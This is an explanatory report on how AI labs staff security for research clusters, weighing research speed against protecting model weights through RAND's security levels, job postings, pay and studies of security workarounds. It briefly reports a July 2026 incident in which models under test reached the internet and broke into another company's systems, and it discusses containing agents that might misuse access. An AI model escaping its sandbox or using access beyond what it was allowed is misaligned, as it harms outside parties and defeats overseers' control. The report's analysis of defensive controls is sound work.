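# Research speed and security staffing at AI labs

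## Research clusters, security teams and how the two conflict

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and test their models on research clusters, which are large groups of linked computers. The term does not cover the machines that serve customers. Each training, testing or other computing job on a cluster is called a workload. Researchers want research velocity, which is the ability to start, change and finish experiments quickly.

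The same machines hold the lab's most valuable property, its trained models. A model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could avoid that expense and run the model for less than half a cent per roughly 750 words. Security staff therefore try to secure the cluster against outside thieves, careless or disgruntled employees and, increasingly, the models themselves.

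### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of scoring answers makes a model better at fixing bugs. They would test this with a reinforcement learning (RL) run, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks, often using tools, and receives a reward for success.

A researcher's code depends on dozens of free software packages written by strangers. If machines in the cluster have open outbound access (engineers say "egress"), meaning they can open connections to the internet or other networks, installing a missing package takes a minute. But a malicious package then runs inside the cluster and can use the same access to send data out. The usual defense is default deny, a rule that blocks every connection that nobody has approved. OpenAI described such a rule for its research clusters in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*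 (2024), with a deliberately short list of permitted destinations. A lab can spare its researchers much of the wait for approval by keeping an internal copy, or mirror, of the public package collections. In a technical report on the July 2026 incident in which models under test reached the internet and broke into another company's systems, OpenAI said it used mirrors for reliability as well as security.

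Next the run needs its data, several thousand broken programs, some from the lab's own storage and some from outside. The most convenient arrangement is standing access, a permission that a person or program holds all the time and not only when a task needs it. A researcher with standing access to all the storage can test an idea at any hour without waiting for approval, but anyone who steals that researcher's account gets the same access. OpenAI's 2024 solution was an internal service called AccessManager, which sends each request to the people entitled to approve it and lets grants for sensitive resources expire.

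Data from outside carries a different risk, because somebody may have planted material in it to corrupt the model. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most heavily protected clusters, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose holding all external data in a separate staging area until it passes screening. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so researchers would be waiting for a check that could still miss planted material.

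To begin training, the run has to load an existing model. Direct access to the weights is the most useful kind because researchers can inspect the model, alter any part and see what changes, but it also provides the most direct way to copy the model. RAND proposed several substitutes. Researchers could call a small set of reviewed functions that pass data through the model and return training signals without exposing the weights. They could run any code alongside the weights on a machine that releases very little output. Or they could work freely with the model in a room with no network connection, as long as they didn't carry any devices in or out.

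Output limits show how narrow the room for compromise can be. RAND suggested that each approved researcher might get 1 gigabyte of output a month, and noted that some models already exceed 1 terabyte. Extracting a terabyte through one account would take about 83 years at that rate. Through fifty accounts it would take 20 months, or two months if the useful part of the weights is a tenth of their apparent size, which RAND advised labs to assume. RAND's other example, a cap on total output of 1 percent of the weights per year, is far safer, but for a terabyte model it leaves fifty researchers about 17 megabytes a month each.

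Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, lists two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls the company has adopted.

Once training starts, the model writes code that runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *But have the weights left the server*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an arrangement in which the sandbox is on a different physical machine from the weights. Researchers want the sandbox to resemble a programmer's computer, because a model that cannot install a package or look something up will fail tasks for reasons that have little to do with its skill. Before the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's sandboxes could include a command line, Python, a browser and package installation. The network rules varied by workload, and OpenAI intended some runs to have no internet access. The risk for the lab is that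 it is running code that no person has read, written by a system being trained to get results.

Finally, researchers have to move scores, logs and sample answers out of the cluster, and a thief would want to use the same route. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. This works because weights are huge and results are usually small. Thiergart and colleagues, who would enforce a similar limit in hardware, note that labs will need other controls if that stops being true. The limit already fails to protect algorithmic secrets, the research ideas that make one lab's training better than another's, because these can amount to a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security*. A later RAND report adds that such ideas are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes them much harder to contain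 than weights.

At some point an experiment will need something the security rules don't cover. The researcher can ask for an exception, which is an approved departure from a rule for a named team, workload or period. Or they can use a workaround, an unapproved way of getting the work done despite the rule. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions are sometimes "vital", provided that compensating controls accompany them.

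### Who does the security work

Companies organise this work in four main ways, and most large ones mix them.

A central security team reports to a head of security and serves the whole company. OpenAI has one for infrastructure. According to an OpenAI job advertisement, the team is responsible for the foundations of both research and customer-facing systems, from hardware to data storage, and "enabling researchers" is among the tenets of the wider security department. A central team can apply the same rule everywhere and notice an attack that affects several groups. But it is removed from individual experiments, and requests for its approval easily pile up.

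An embedded security engineer works day to day inside a research or product team. In the example above, this engineer would hear about the RL run while it was still being planned, and could suggest a design that needs no exception. However, every team would need its own engineer, and such specialists are scarce. An embedded engineer may also come to share the team's view of its deadlines.

A cheaper option is a security champion, an ordinary member of an engineering team who takes on security duties part-time. The champion is typically the first person colleagues ask about security and the team's link to the central security team. The obvious weakness is that the champion has to fit this work around their main job.

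The remaining approach is to put security into shared tools. A platform team (engineers who build internal systems for other engineers) supplies a package mirror, a ready-made sandbox or a service like AccessManager, chosen so that the convenient tool is also the safe one. This depends on a division of labour that Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* sets out, in which researchers use the cluster but don't build it. They submit jobs with a certain set of permissions, and the infrastructure isolates each job from everything else. The drawback is that a flaw in a shared tool affects every team's work.

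Comparisons between companies often use the security ratio, the number of security staff per 100 engineers (or per 100 employees, where stated). It counts central and embedded staff reasonably well, but usually omits champions, as well as platform engineers whose job title does not mention security. A low ratio may therefore reflect either neglect or good tools.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND published a scale of how well a lab protects its weights, based on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 employees of leading AI companies. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

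- SL1 stops amateurs. It takes multifactor login, basic access controls and a reputable cloud provider, and the security team may be one person.
- SL2 stops most professional but opportunistic attackers. The lab keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, logs every sensitive action and applies standard industry practice without gaps. Insiders are outside its scope.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. Nobody reads the weights directly, two people approve each change to sensitive code, and permissions lapse unless renewed. RAND would let at most 100 people run arbitrary code beside the weights with capped output, and at most 20 make copies.
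- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. Hardware, not software, limits what leaves the weight store, and the security team has the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want.
- SL5 stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Except for copies in customer service, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, behind eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

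RAND offered the levels as benchmarks and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but they have become common vocabulary. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) used them to predict the security of American and Chinese AI projects and extended them to algorithmic secrets. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. As she said, this was one informed person's guess, and it predates the changes of 2026.

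SL5 remains a goal. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The group's standard was at version 0.1 in March 2026 and covered mainly the items that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard but do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

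### What strict security costs research

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about the measures at SL4 and SL5 that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The worry about speed is mostly about feedback. A researcher who tries ten small variations in a day learns something from each before choosing the next, so requiring a signature before each one does more damage than the minutes lost to signing. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding where the weights are kept and require every program there to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. They accept that these rules may make training across several sites infeasible. Safety research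 would suffer too. RAND observed that popular software for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights and so would not work with any of the substitutes RAND proposed.

Thiergart, an advocate of SL5, conceded in 2025 that government-style compartments, in which staff know only their own piece of the work, would reduce labs' productivity prohibitively, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. OpenAI later reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from raising its standards in summer 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

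Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He said that labs were measuring their security against that of random startups, even though they were already developing the key algorithmic secrets and would soon face the full force of foreign espionage. If a rival can copy a year's work, it also benefits from whatever speed the lab gained through loose access. Thiergart adds that a lab whose rivals have caught up still has to fear sabotage. This reasoning seems right, but it is hard to act on inside a company because researchers notice a delayed experiment within the week, while a theft may never come to light. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that weighs only the harms it can see will probably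 choose too little security.

RAND thought that well-designed interfaces to the weights could significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole cluster. They limit the strictest rules to small enclaves around the weights and let unreviewed experimental code run elsewhere, in confined machines with few privileges. Redwood Research adds that isolation is often convenient for researchers, because it stops them from accidentally breaking each other's work. However, it makes computing less efficient. Redwood expects this balance to shift as AI agents take over more research. Agents could tolerate tedious permission rules that people resent, but labs may also be tempted to drop the isolation to use their machines more efficiently.

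The case for better tools looks strong for packages, data and sandboxes, but it is weaker for researchers who need the weights themselves. RAND's most flexible option for those researchers is the sealed room, which it called promising but expensive and hard to scale. A lab also has to assign engineers to build any of these tools.

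## Who secures the research clusters, according to job postings

AI labs publish little about how they organise security work, so their job postings are some of the best public evidence on who protects research clusters. A posting usually names the team, its duties and the colleagues it works with, and often gives the pay. But it only describes a job the lab wants to fill. It doesn't show whether the lab hired anyone, how many people already do the work, or whether those people can refuse a researcher's request. Labs also write postings to attract applicants, and may make relations between security and research sound smoother than they are.

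### OpenAI's Infrastructure Security team

Infrastructure Security (InfraSec), a group within OpenAI's central Security department, secures the company's research clusters. According to the job posting *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, the group covers clusters of GPUs (the processors that train models), the networks and data centres around them, storage, and the pathways people and programs use to access model weights. InfraSec also looks after customer-facing systems, so researchers compete with others for its time.

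The engineer's projects include encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model that the cluster saves during training so that a run can resume after a fault. Someone who steals a checkpoint has the model's weights from that point in training, unless OpenAI has encrypted the file and kept the key elsewhere. Other projects are network isolation, machine identity (a way for each computer to prove which one it is) and the management of secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use to reach one another. OpenAI wants its controls to hold against insiders as well as outside attackers, so InfraSec has to restrict some of the people that the department's tenet of "enabling researchers" commits it to help.

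Researchers appear in that tenet but not in the security engineer's list of duties. OpenAI's posting for a *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* does include them among the duties. The engineer has to work with infrastructure and research engineers to build security into the clusters while keeping training fast. This engineer writes the shared services that largely determine how long a researcher waits: proxies that control outbound access, brokers that grant permissions and systems that manage keys. AccessManager, the approval service OpenAI described in 2024, acts as a broker. A fault in such a service can delay every team that depends on it, which is presumably why OpenAI asks for experience with highly reliable systems.

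The trade-off is most explicit in the senior job, OpenAI's *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security*. The principal engineer owns one or more of these services from design to long-term operation, leads launches jointly with research engineering teams and plans how to move critical workflows onto new controls. OpenAI expects the designs to balance security with reliability, delay and "developer ergonomics", meaning how easy the service is for other engineers to use. The posting does not specify who decides if a research team thinks the balance is wrong.

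All three jobs are on central teams rather than research teams. The people in them work with research engineers, but OpenAI's word for this is "partner", which could mean anything from a monthly meeting to weeks at neighbouring desks.

Two other OpenAI teams work on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The Agent Security team, described in the posting *Security Engineer, Agent Security*, is part of the Security department and protects company assets and customer data from the risks that agents bring. The Agent Safety team is part of Safety Systems instead. In *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations*, OpenAI is recruiting someone to build controls for internal and external use, such as automated review of an agent's actions, and to integrate them with sandboxes and permissions.

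The Agent Safety researcher also has to measure how many harmful actions the controls miss, how often they block actions unnecessarily, how much approval work they create and how much delay they add. A lab would need similar figures to know how much its security rules hinder human researchers. None of the three InfraSec postings lists collecting them as a duty.

### Anthropic's central security teams

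Anthropic also has a central Security Engineering team, but divides the work more finely. Its *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* posting (2026) lists four areas: identity and secrets, infrastructure security, the security of developers' tools and outside software, and "secure frameworks", which are ready-made components for other engineers to use. A new hire owns one or two of these areas. The team decides how people and programs prove their identity on the training infrastructure, and designs the cryptography that protects model weights. It works with research, product and infrastructure teams, and wants other teams to build some of their own security under its guidance.

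As of August 2026, Anthropic still described this as "largely greenfield work", meaning that much of it starts from scratch. That is a little surprising, because the company had announced more than 100 security controls fifteen months earlier. Anthropic may be replacing early systems it has outgrown.

Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* is a more junior job in the same team. It covers encryption, access controls and network segmentation for large AI clusters. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Anthropic mentions partnership with research in its description of the team, but not among this engineer's responsibilities.

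The manager described in Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Cloud Security* posting works more closely with researchers, joining research teams from the start of a design. The manager is responsible for controls on weights, customer data and training data. Anthropic wants self-service patterns that let teams set up what they need without waiting for a security engineer or accidentally leaving a security gap. It prefers candidates who have served "technical internal customers", a description that fits researchers. It also wants the team's culture to balance "security rigor with development velocity".

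Two further jobs at Anthropic involve securing the machines themselves. The *Security Engineer, Operating Systems* removes unnecessary components from the operating system and limits what the rest can do, while weighing "extreme security requirements" against the needs of researchers who train models. The *Systems Integrity Security Architect* works on the software that runs before the operating system starts, designs ways for a machine to prove that nobody has tampered with it, and sets policies for systems in which several people must authorise an action. The architect must do this "without impacting training performance".

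Security controls here can slow research without making researchers wait for approval, because a control that slightly slows every machine makes every run longer. Both roles appear to be central, and both work with researchers only indirectly. The colleagues Anthropic names are mainly the teams that run its containers (isolated packages of software) and infrastructure.

*Team Pillars*, an undated Anthropic guide for applicants, describes the department more fully, but it is hosted outside Anthropic's own website and so deserves a little less weight. It assigns outbound access and cluster permissions to an Infrastructure Security team, which aims for security to be "never a blocker for new compute environments". The team could meet that aim by having safe defaults ready before a new cluster opens, or by letting the cluster open without them. The guide does not specify which happens when time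 runs short.

The Identity and Secrets team has the newer problem of adapting access systems to agents that work on research tasks for hours without supervision. These agents need their own permissions. Standing access would be convenient here too, but the model itself could misuse it. Anthropic's stated goal is to give each person or program the right access at the right time and nothing more.

The guide also mentions security champions, but only as an aspiration that "every engineer" could be one, which is looser than a formal scheme.

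### Anthropic's Security Labs

Only one Anthropic posting describes embedded work. It is for Security Labs, an experimental team within Anthropic's security department whose engineers work inside research teams while testing whether those teams could do their jobs under much stricter controls. The embedding presumably lasts as long as the project, so a research team would not gain a permanent security specialist to consult about its next experiment.

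There are two versions of the posting. The undated one, Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer*, appears to be the earlier. In it, Anthropic links the team to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety and security commitments. Anthropic says the policy commits it to launching structured security research projects, each lasting about six months and with criteria for when to stop.

The first project on the list was to build a mock research environment under extreme isolation and physical security. The engineers would test whether the core workflows of the groups working on pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training), RL, and inference (running a trained model) still functioned there, and record exactly where they broke. Anthropic wanted "real measurement of productivity impact" and a list of pain points to guide the design of permanent environments.

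This trial is close to the experiment needed to inform the debate over strict security. Interviews like RAND's cannot establish how much the strictest measures would harm productivity. A trial could show whether isolation adds an hour or a week to a typical RL run, and whether most of the loss comes from a few problems that engineers could fix. But it could underestimate the harm, because people may tolerate restrictions for six months that they would resent in a permanent job, and a mock environment may contain little work that anyone urgently needs.

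Another project would prototype a system in which "even internal research workflows never touch raw model weights". Researchers would have to work through an API, a fixed set of requests that a program accepts and answers, much like the reviewed functions RAND proposed. Ordinary training could probably adapt to this, but interpretability and other work that needs the weights themselves would be harder to accommodate. A prototype would help show how common such work is.

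The portfolio also included AI-assisted security tools, cryptographic proof of which model is running in production, and confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is using it. Anthropic described confidential computing as an open question rather than a committed plan. It also said that an experiment is unfinished if it works on one cluster but not on a hundred.

The rewritten version, Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* (2026), is dated 17 July 2026 on a job board. It replaces the mock environment with a prototype cluster that runs real training and research workloads. The cluster's stated purpose is to find out where productivity breaks and "what we'd need to invent to get it back". Projects now take weeks, and the engineers choose them. Each project ends with either a handover to the Anthropic team that will run the result or a written account of what the engineers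 learned.

Real workloads should produce better evidence because they come with real deadlines and users. The shorter schedule may be a disadvantage, though. A few weeks is long enough to discover that a package won't install or that a data transfer takes all night, but probably too short to reveal problems that develop slowly, such as researchers avoiding ambitious experiments because the approvals are tiresome.

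The API-only project is missing from the July list. Anthropic may have finished it, abandoned it, handed it to another team or folded it into the prototype cluster. Since Anthropic says the portfolio changes as the team learns, the omission is weak evidence for any one of these explanations. The July text also does not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still regards these projects as a commitment.

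Some of the new projects would change researchers' daily work. In one, software would build a cluster for a single workload and destroy it within hours, so that an intruder could not stay for long. Researchers often prefer a machine that still has yesterday's files and packages. If the automatic rebuild is quick and complete, they may hardly notice the change, but otherwise they will spend the start of each day restoring their tools.

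In its job posting, Anthropic mentions a project success rate of 30 percent and describes the team as "on a prove-out", which suggests that the team's future is not yet secure. Anthropic wants the results to become costed contingency plans that it could carry out at short notice. The SL5 Task Force has a similar goal. Neither version of Anthropic's posting contains any results.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

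Google DeepMind can leave much of the work of securing its research clusters to its parent company. Its *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team* leads a group that attacks DeepMind's own AI agents to find their flaws. According to the job posting, conventional infrastructure protection is handled in collaboration with Google. This lets the group concentrate on the agents and models. The people who secure DeepMind's clusters therefore probably hold general Google security jobs, so a count of DeepMind's own security roles would miss them.

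The other DeepMind jobs are research posts. One is Google's *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* (2026). Another, on model threat defence, involves stopping outsiders from extracting a model's capabilities without permission. Google DeepMind wants the person in this job to weigh those defences against the model's performance, which is a trade-off between security and product quality and has little to do with how fast researchers can work.

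The engineer in Meta's job posting *Security Engineer, GenAI* belongs to a product security team and works directly with Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, to protect AI products rather than research clusters. Meta has also put security specialists inside its research organisations. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), the company hired three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, and members of their team. Bo Li and Dawn Song report to an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Sanmi Koyejo reports to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. These reporting lines put security expertise closer to research than a central department would. However, the internal memo that Axios quoted was about products and agents, so it does not show who secures the clusters.

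xAI, which now recruits as SpaceXAI, places the job in SpaceXAI's *Infrastructure Security Engineer* (2026) in a central information security department. The work may span its AI systems, the social network X and the payment service X Money. Experience in banking is one of the preferred skills, as is experience of securing AI workloads. The engineer works closely with engineering teams, but the text mentions neither researchers nor model weights.

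An earlier advertisement, xAI's *Infrastructure Security Engineer, Datacenter* (2025), was a closer match. Its requirements included managing GPU clusters and securing "bare metal", meaning physical machines with no virtualisation layer. xAI published the advertisement in December 2025 and has since closed it, which may mean that the company filled the job or withdrew it.

Some of the responsibility lies outside the labs. In the job posting *Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence*, a company that supplies computing capacity for training describes the weights on its machines as the most valuable and most targeted artifacts in technology. It also tells applicants that it drives everything forward as fast as possible. A supplier can evidently face the same conflict between speed and security as the labs, and its security staff do not appear in any lab's headcount.

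### Pay and posting dates

The dates in the table may not all be when the jobs were first published. Anthropic's recruitment system records when it first published the Staff+ job, but the dates for the Senior and Security Labs jobs come from a job board, which may have copied the advertisements later. The board's copy of the Senior job is Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* (2026). The first OpenAI date comes from an investor's job site, which carried OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* (2025). The pay for the xAI job comes from xAI's *Infrastructure Security Engineer, Datacenter*, another copy of the closed advertisement.

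| Role | Place in the company | Contact with researchers | Annual pay before equity | Posting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security engineer | Central | In the department's tenets only | $266,000–$445,000 | 7 October 2025 |
| OpenAI, software engineer | Central | Partners with research engineers | $266,000–$445,000 | None given |
| OpenAI, principal engineer | Central | Leads launches with research engineers | $401,000–$510,000 | None given |
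| OpenAI, agent safety researcher | Safety Systems | Research role | $380,000–$500,000 | None given |
| Anthropic, Staff+ engineer | Central | Partners with research | $405,000–$485,000 | 13 February 2026 |
| Anthropic, senior engineer | Central | Team partners with research | $320,000–$405,000 | 26 June 2026 |
| Anthropic, cloud security manager | Central | Partners with research | $405,000 | None given |
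| Anthropic, operating systems | Central | Indirect | $300,000–$405,000 | None given |
| Anthropic, systems integrity | Central | Indirect | $300,000–$405,000 | None given |
| Anthropic, Security Labs | Experimental team in security | Embedded during projects | $405,000–$485,000 | 17 July 2026 |
| Google, DeepMind research engineer | Research | Research role | $174,000–$252,000 | 27 May 2026 |
| SpaceXAI, infrastructure | Central | None mentioned | $100,000–$258,000 | 26 March 2026 |
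| xAI, data centre | Not stated | None mentioned | $200,000–$340,000 | 10 December 2025 |

OpenAI and Anthropic pay security engineers well above the market. The median salary for security engineers on the job board that carried Anthropic's advertisement was $210,000, based on 112 disclosed salaries, while the lowest figure in any of the Anthropic postings is $300,000. In October 2025, OpenAI offered its InfraSec security engineers between $325,000 and $405,000 in San Francisco, Seattle or New York, and it has since raised the maximum to $445,000, according to its careers page. At these salaries, embedding an engineer in every research team would be a considerable expense even for a rich lab.

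### Known headcounts

The best public figures for a lab's security staff are old and cover only Anthropic. They come from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who now runs the non-profit Palisade Research. Ladish recalled that at one point in 2022 he and Ben Mann were the whole team, and both were part-time. By the time of the talk, he said, the team had grown to "a few dozen people" under Jason Clinton, who had come from Google, and Anthropic planned to double it soon. Ladish had left in 2022, so he gave these later figures as an outsider.

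If the doubling went ahead, the team would have reached about 50 to 100 people, but no public source seems to confirm that. No comparable figure seems to exist for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Counting open jobs would not provide these figures, because one posting can lead to several hires or none. Anthropic's Staff+ job was still on its recruitment system six months after it first appeared. Postings also leave out internal moves, such as Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers. Without current headcounts, outsiders cannot calculate a lab's ratio of security staff to engineers and compare it with the ratios at other technology companies.

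Growth from two part-timers to a few dozen people in two years is fast, but at the end of that period Ladish guessed that most labs were still between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. He estimated that SL5 would cost roughly a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that he had not calibrated the estimate well. He attributed the shortfall to commercial pressure, because although labs have good reasons to protect valuable property, a lab that spent so much on security would fall behind rivals that didn't.

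RAND expects a security team at SL4 to have the authority to refuse compromises. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic postings grants that authority. The engineers design controls, lead reviews, set some policies and persuade colleagues, and Anthropic repeatedly asks for people who can "navigate complex organizational dynamics". The postings suggest that much of the daily work is negotiation, but security staff may still have a veto, since a company could give one to its head of security without mentioning it in an advertisement for engineers.

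### The staffing commitments of December 2026

Outside pressure has recently led some AI companies to commit to staffing deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their September accord with the administration contained four commitments but no deadlines.

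Each company is to announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by the same deadline. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

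These teams will not necessarily secure research clusters. Their stated subject is model safety, and the announcement does not mention stolen weights or careless employees. Their work overlaps with cluster security in the controls, which are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A lab can hardly ensure that without controlling its sandboxes' outbound access, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the infrastructure security teams do at least part of that work.

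The commitment to form a team may change little by itself. The published terms set no minimum size and do not require new hires, so a company could probably comply by designating a group it already has. OpenAI's Agent Safety team, for instance, already builds and tests controls on what agents do. The auditor adds more because it comes from outside the company, but its value will depend on whether the labs show it the exceptions they have granted as well as their written rules.

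## How exceptions to security rules arise and persist

No AI lab has published a record of the exceptions it grants to its security rules, so the best evidence on how exceptions arise comes from ordinary workplaces. This evidence includes interviews with office staff, an audit of a US government agency and Google's account of rebuilding its internal network. The comparison with AI researchers seems fair because employers judged these workers mainly on the work they finished, and security rules often slowed that work down.

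### Four routes to loose access

A permissive default, a setting chosen for each workload, a formal exception and a workaround can each give a research team more access than the security rules are meant to allow.

When the default is permissive, a team can get access without anyone deciding to grant it. Engineers might launch a new cluster with unrestricted outbound access for testing, and researchers then come to depend on that access. There is no request to review and no set date for reconsidering the access.

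When a setting is chosen for each workload, as with OpenAI's network rules before July 2026, the person choosing it may be whoever launches the job. The choice then goes into a configuration file that security staff may never read. A researcher who copies an old job to start a new one also copies its permissions.

A formal exception leaves the best record because one person requests it and another approves it. Workarounds are the least documented, and the security team may learn of one only after something goes wrong. Loose access can also involve equipment outside the lab. A later section describes one example, a personal server at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

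A lab's list of approved exceptions shows only some of the ways its access controls are loose. A short list may mean that the lab is strict, or that its default permissions are so broad that nobody needs to ask for more. Restricting one way of getting access can also push people to another. If approvals are slow, some researchers will find a workaround, and if managers keep renewing an exception, it effectively becomes a default.

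### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on how compliance burdened or benefited them personally, and on how they thought it hurt or helped the company. They followed the rules until the effort reached a certain limit, then stopped. Beautement and colleagues called this limited supply of effort the compliance budget, and argued that companies should use it where compliance matters most.

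The budget covers all the rules together. Kirlappos (2016), in the doctoral thesis *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, explains that the burdens of separate rules add up, and that people will tolerate less of them when a deadline is close. A security team can therefore easily misjudge a new rule, for example by considering a five-minute approval without the six others a researcher has already dealt with that day.

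Perceived burden also matters more than measurable burden, according to Sasse's lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*. Sasse counts failure, delay and having to start again as burdens, along with effort. These could be large on a research cluster. A network rule takes a fraction of a second to block a download, but if the block stops an overnight training run, the researcher loses the night and has to queue for machines again.

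Kirlappos cites earlier research by Weirich, who found that people who insist on security rules can lose colleagues' trust or look paranoid. A researcher who refuses to lend a teammate a login the evening before a deadline may face the same reaction, even if the security team would approve of the refusal.

Seventeen interviews are enough to show that some people reason this way, but not to show how large the budget is or how many approvals a day would exhaust it.

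### Shadow security

A larger study found that people who break a security rule often replace it with a practice of their own. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of one multinational company. The employees worked in the US or the UK, in departments that included network maintenance, finance, marketing and IT. The company invited them through its email newsletter, and the researchers scheduled the first 120 who replied.

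All 118 people understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, so ignorance was not the main problem. But 53 had found that security mechanisms blocked their main task, and 47 described secure procedures that slowed their work. Slow IT support had led 38 to devise their own solutions at times, and 13 mentioned using colleagues' accounts because getting their own took too long. One described a new team member who waited about four months for access, used other people's logins in the meantime, and left shortly after getting it.

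Kirlappos and colleagues call these substitutes shadow security, meaning measures staff devise when they think the official ones are unworkable. One employee carried two company laptops, a locked one for everyday work and an unlocked one for installing software. Others copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards. These employees were trying to be careful, but their precautions didn't necessarily address the risks the company faced.

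Twenty-nine participants said their managers controlled access to data, yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. Managers also had targets to meet, so they had reason to tolerate whatever kept their teams productive. Research leads at an AI lab would have the same incentive if they could approve access for their own teams.

The participants volunteered to discuss security, so they may be unusually careful about it or unusually annoyed by it, which could skew the counts. The interviewers also didn't press anyone to admit breaking rules, so the true figures could well be higher. Kirlappos later extended the research to a second organisation, bringing the total to 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses, and found shadow security there too.

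A separate survey, *What Do You Think About Your Company's Leaks?* (2020), suggests that many violations are accidental. It found that 21.2 percent of participants had deliberately bypassed a security policy, while 43.7 percent had done so unknowingly. Some participants who gave reasons said the policies were too obscure for them to know what they could do with a document. Bypassing showed no correlation with computer skills, so technically expert researchers may not behave any better.

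Companies usually respond to violations with discipline or training. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that neither works well while the rule remains impractical. Violations are too common to punish everyone, and staff see training about an unworkable rule as more wasted time. Their irritation can then spread to rules that are easy to follow. Security managers who blame users for these problems tend to add controls, which use up more of the compliance budget.

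Feedback might break this cycle, but eight participants said the company ignored the problems they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a security team can easily mistake the resulting lack of reports for success.

Engineers can enforce default deny in a research cluster's network, so researchers who dislike the rule can't simply ignore it. *Determinants of information security policy compliance* (2026) argues that an organisation's resilience now depends much less on technical barriers than on how individual users behave. This may be true of an office, where the policy on memory sticks relies largely on goodwill. Researchers on a cluster will still want the access that default deny blocks, and much of that demand will probably turn into requests for formal exceptions.

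### What happens to a formal exception

Suppose a team needs one RL run to reach an outside website for two weeks. A sound exception would have:

- a named owner, who answers for it and has to hand it over on leaving the team;
- a reason, such as why an internal copy of the site would not be enough;
- a substitute control, such as logging every connection and keeping unreleased models off those machines;
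- an expiry date, after which the connection closes automatically unless someone renews it.

Organisations with written rules for accepting security risks do not always follow them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) handbook requires staff who accept a risk to record what it is, how serious it is, why they can't remove it and how long the acceptance lasts. The CFPB must also authorise each system before using it. But the *2025 Audit of the CFPB's Information Security Program*, by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, which oversees the agency, found 35 systems without a current authorisation. Fourteen had expired authorisations, and the other 21 had never gone through the process and relied on memos that accepted the risk without documented analysis.

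Staffing is part of the explanation. About 65 people supported the CFPB's security programme at the start of 2025, roughly two-thirds of them contractors, and in February the agency lost the contractors who did its continuous monitoring. But managers had signed 19 of the 21 memos before then, so most of the problem predates the cuts. The CFPB protested that the auditors had "not once" questioned its use of memos, and the Federal Reserve OIG replied that it had raised concerns about one system in 2024. Either way, the agency had evidently come to see departures from its own process as normal.

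One of the three CFPB systems that the auditors chose for closer testing also lacked an authorisation, the inspector general reported in *Terminations of the 2025 Security Control Reviews for Three CFPB Systems* (2026).

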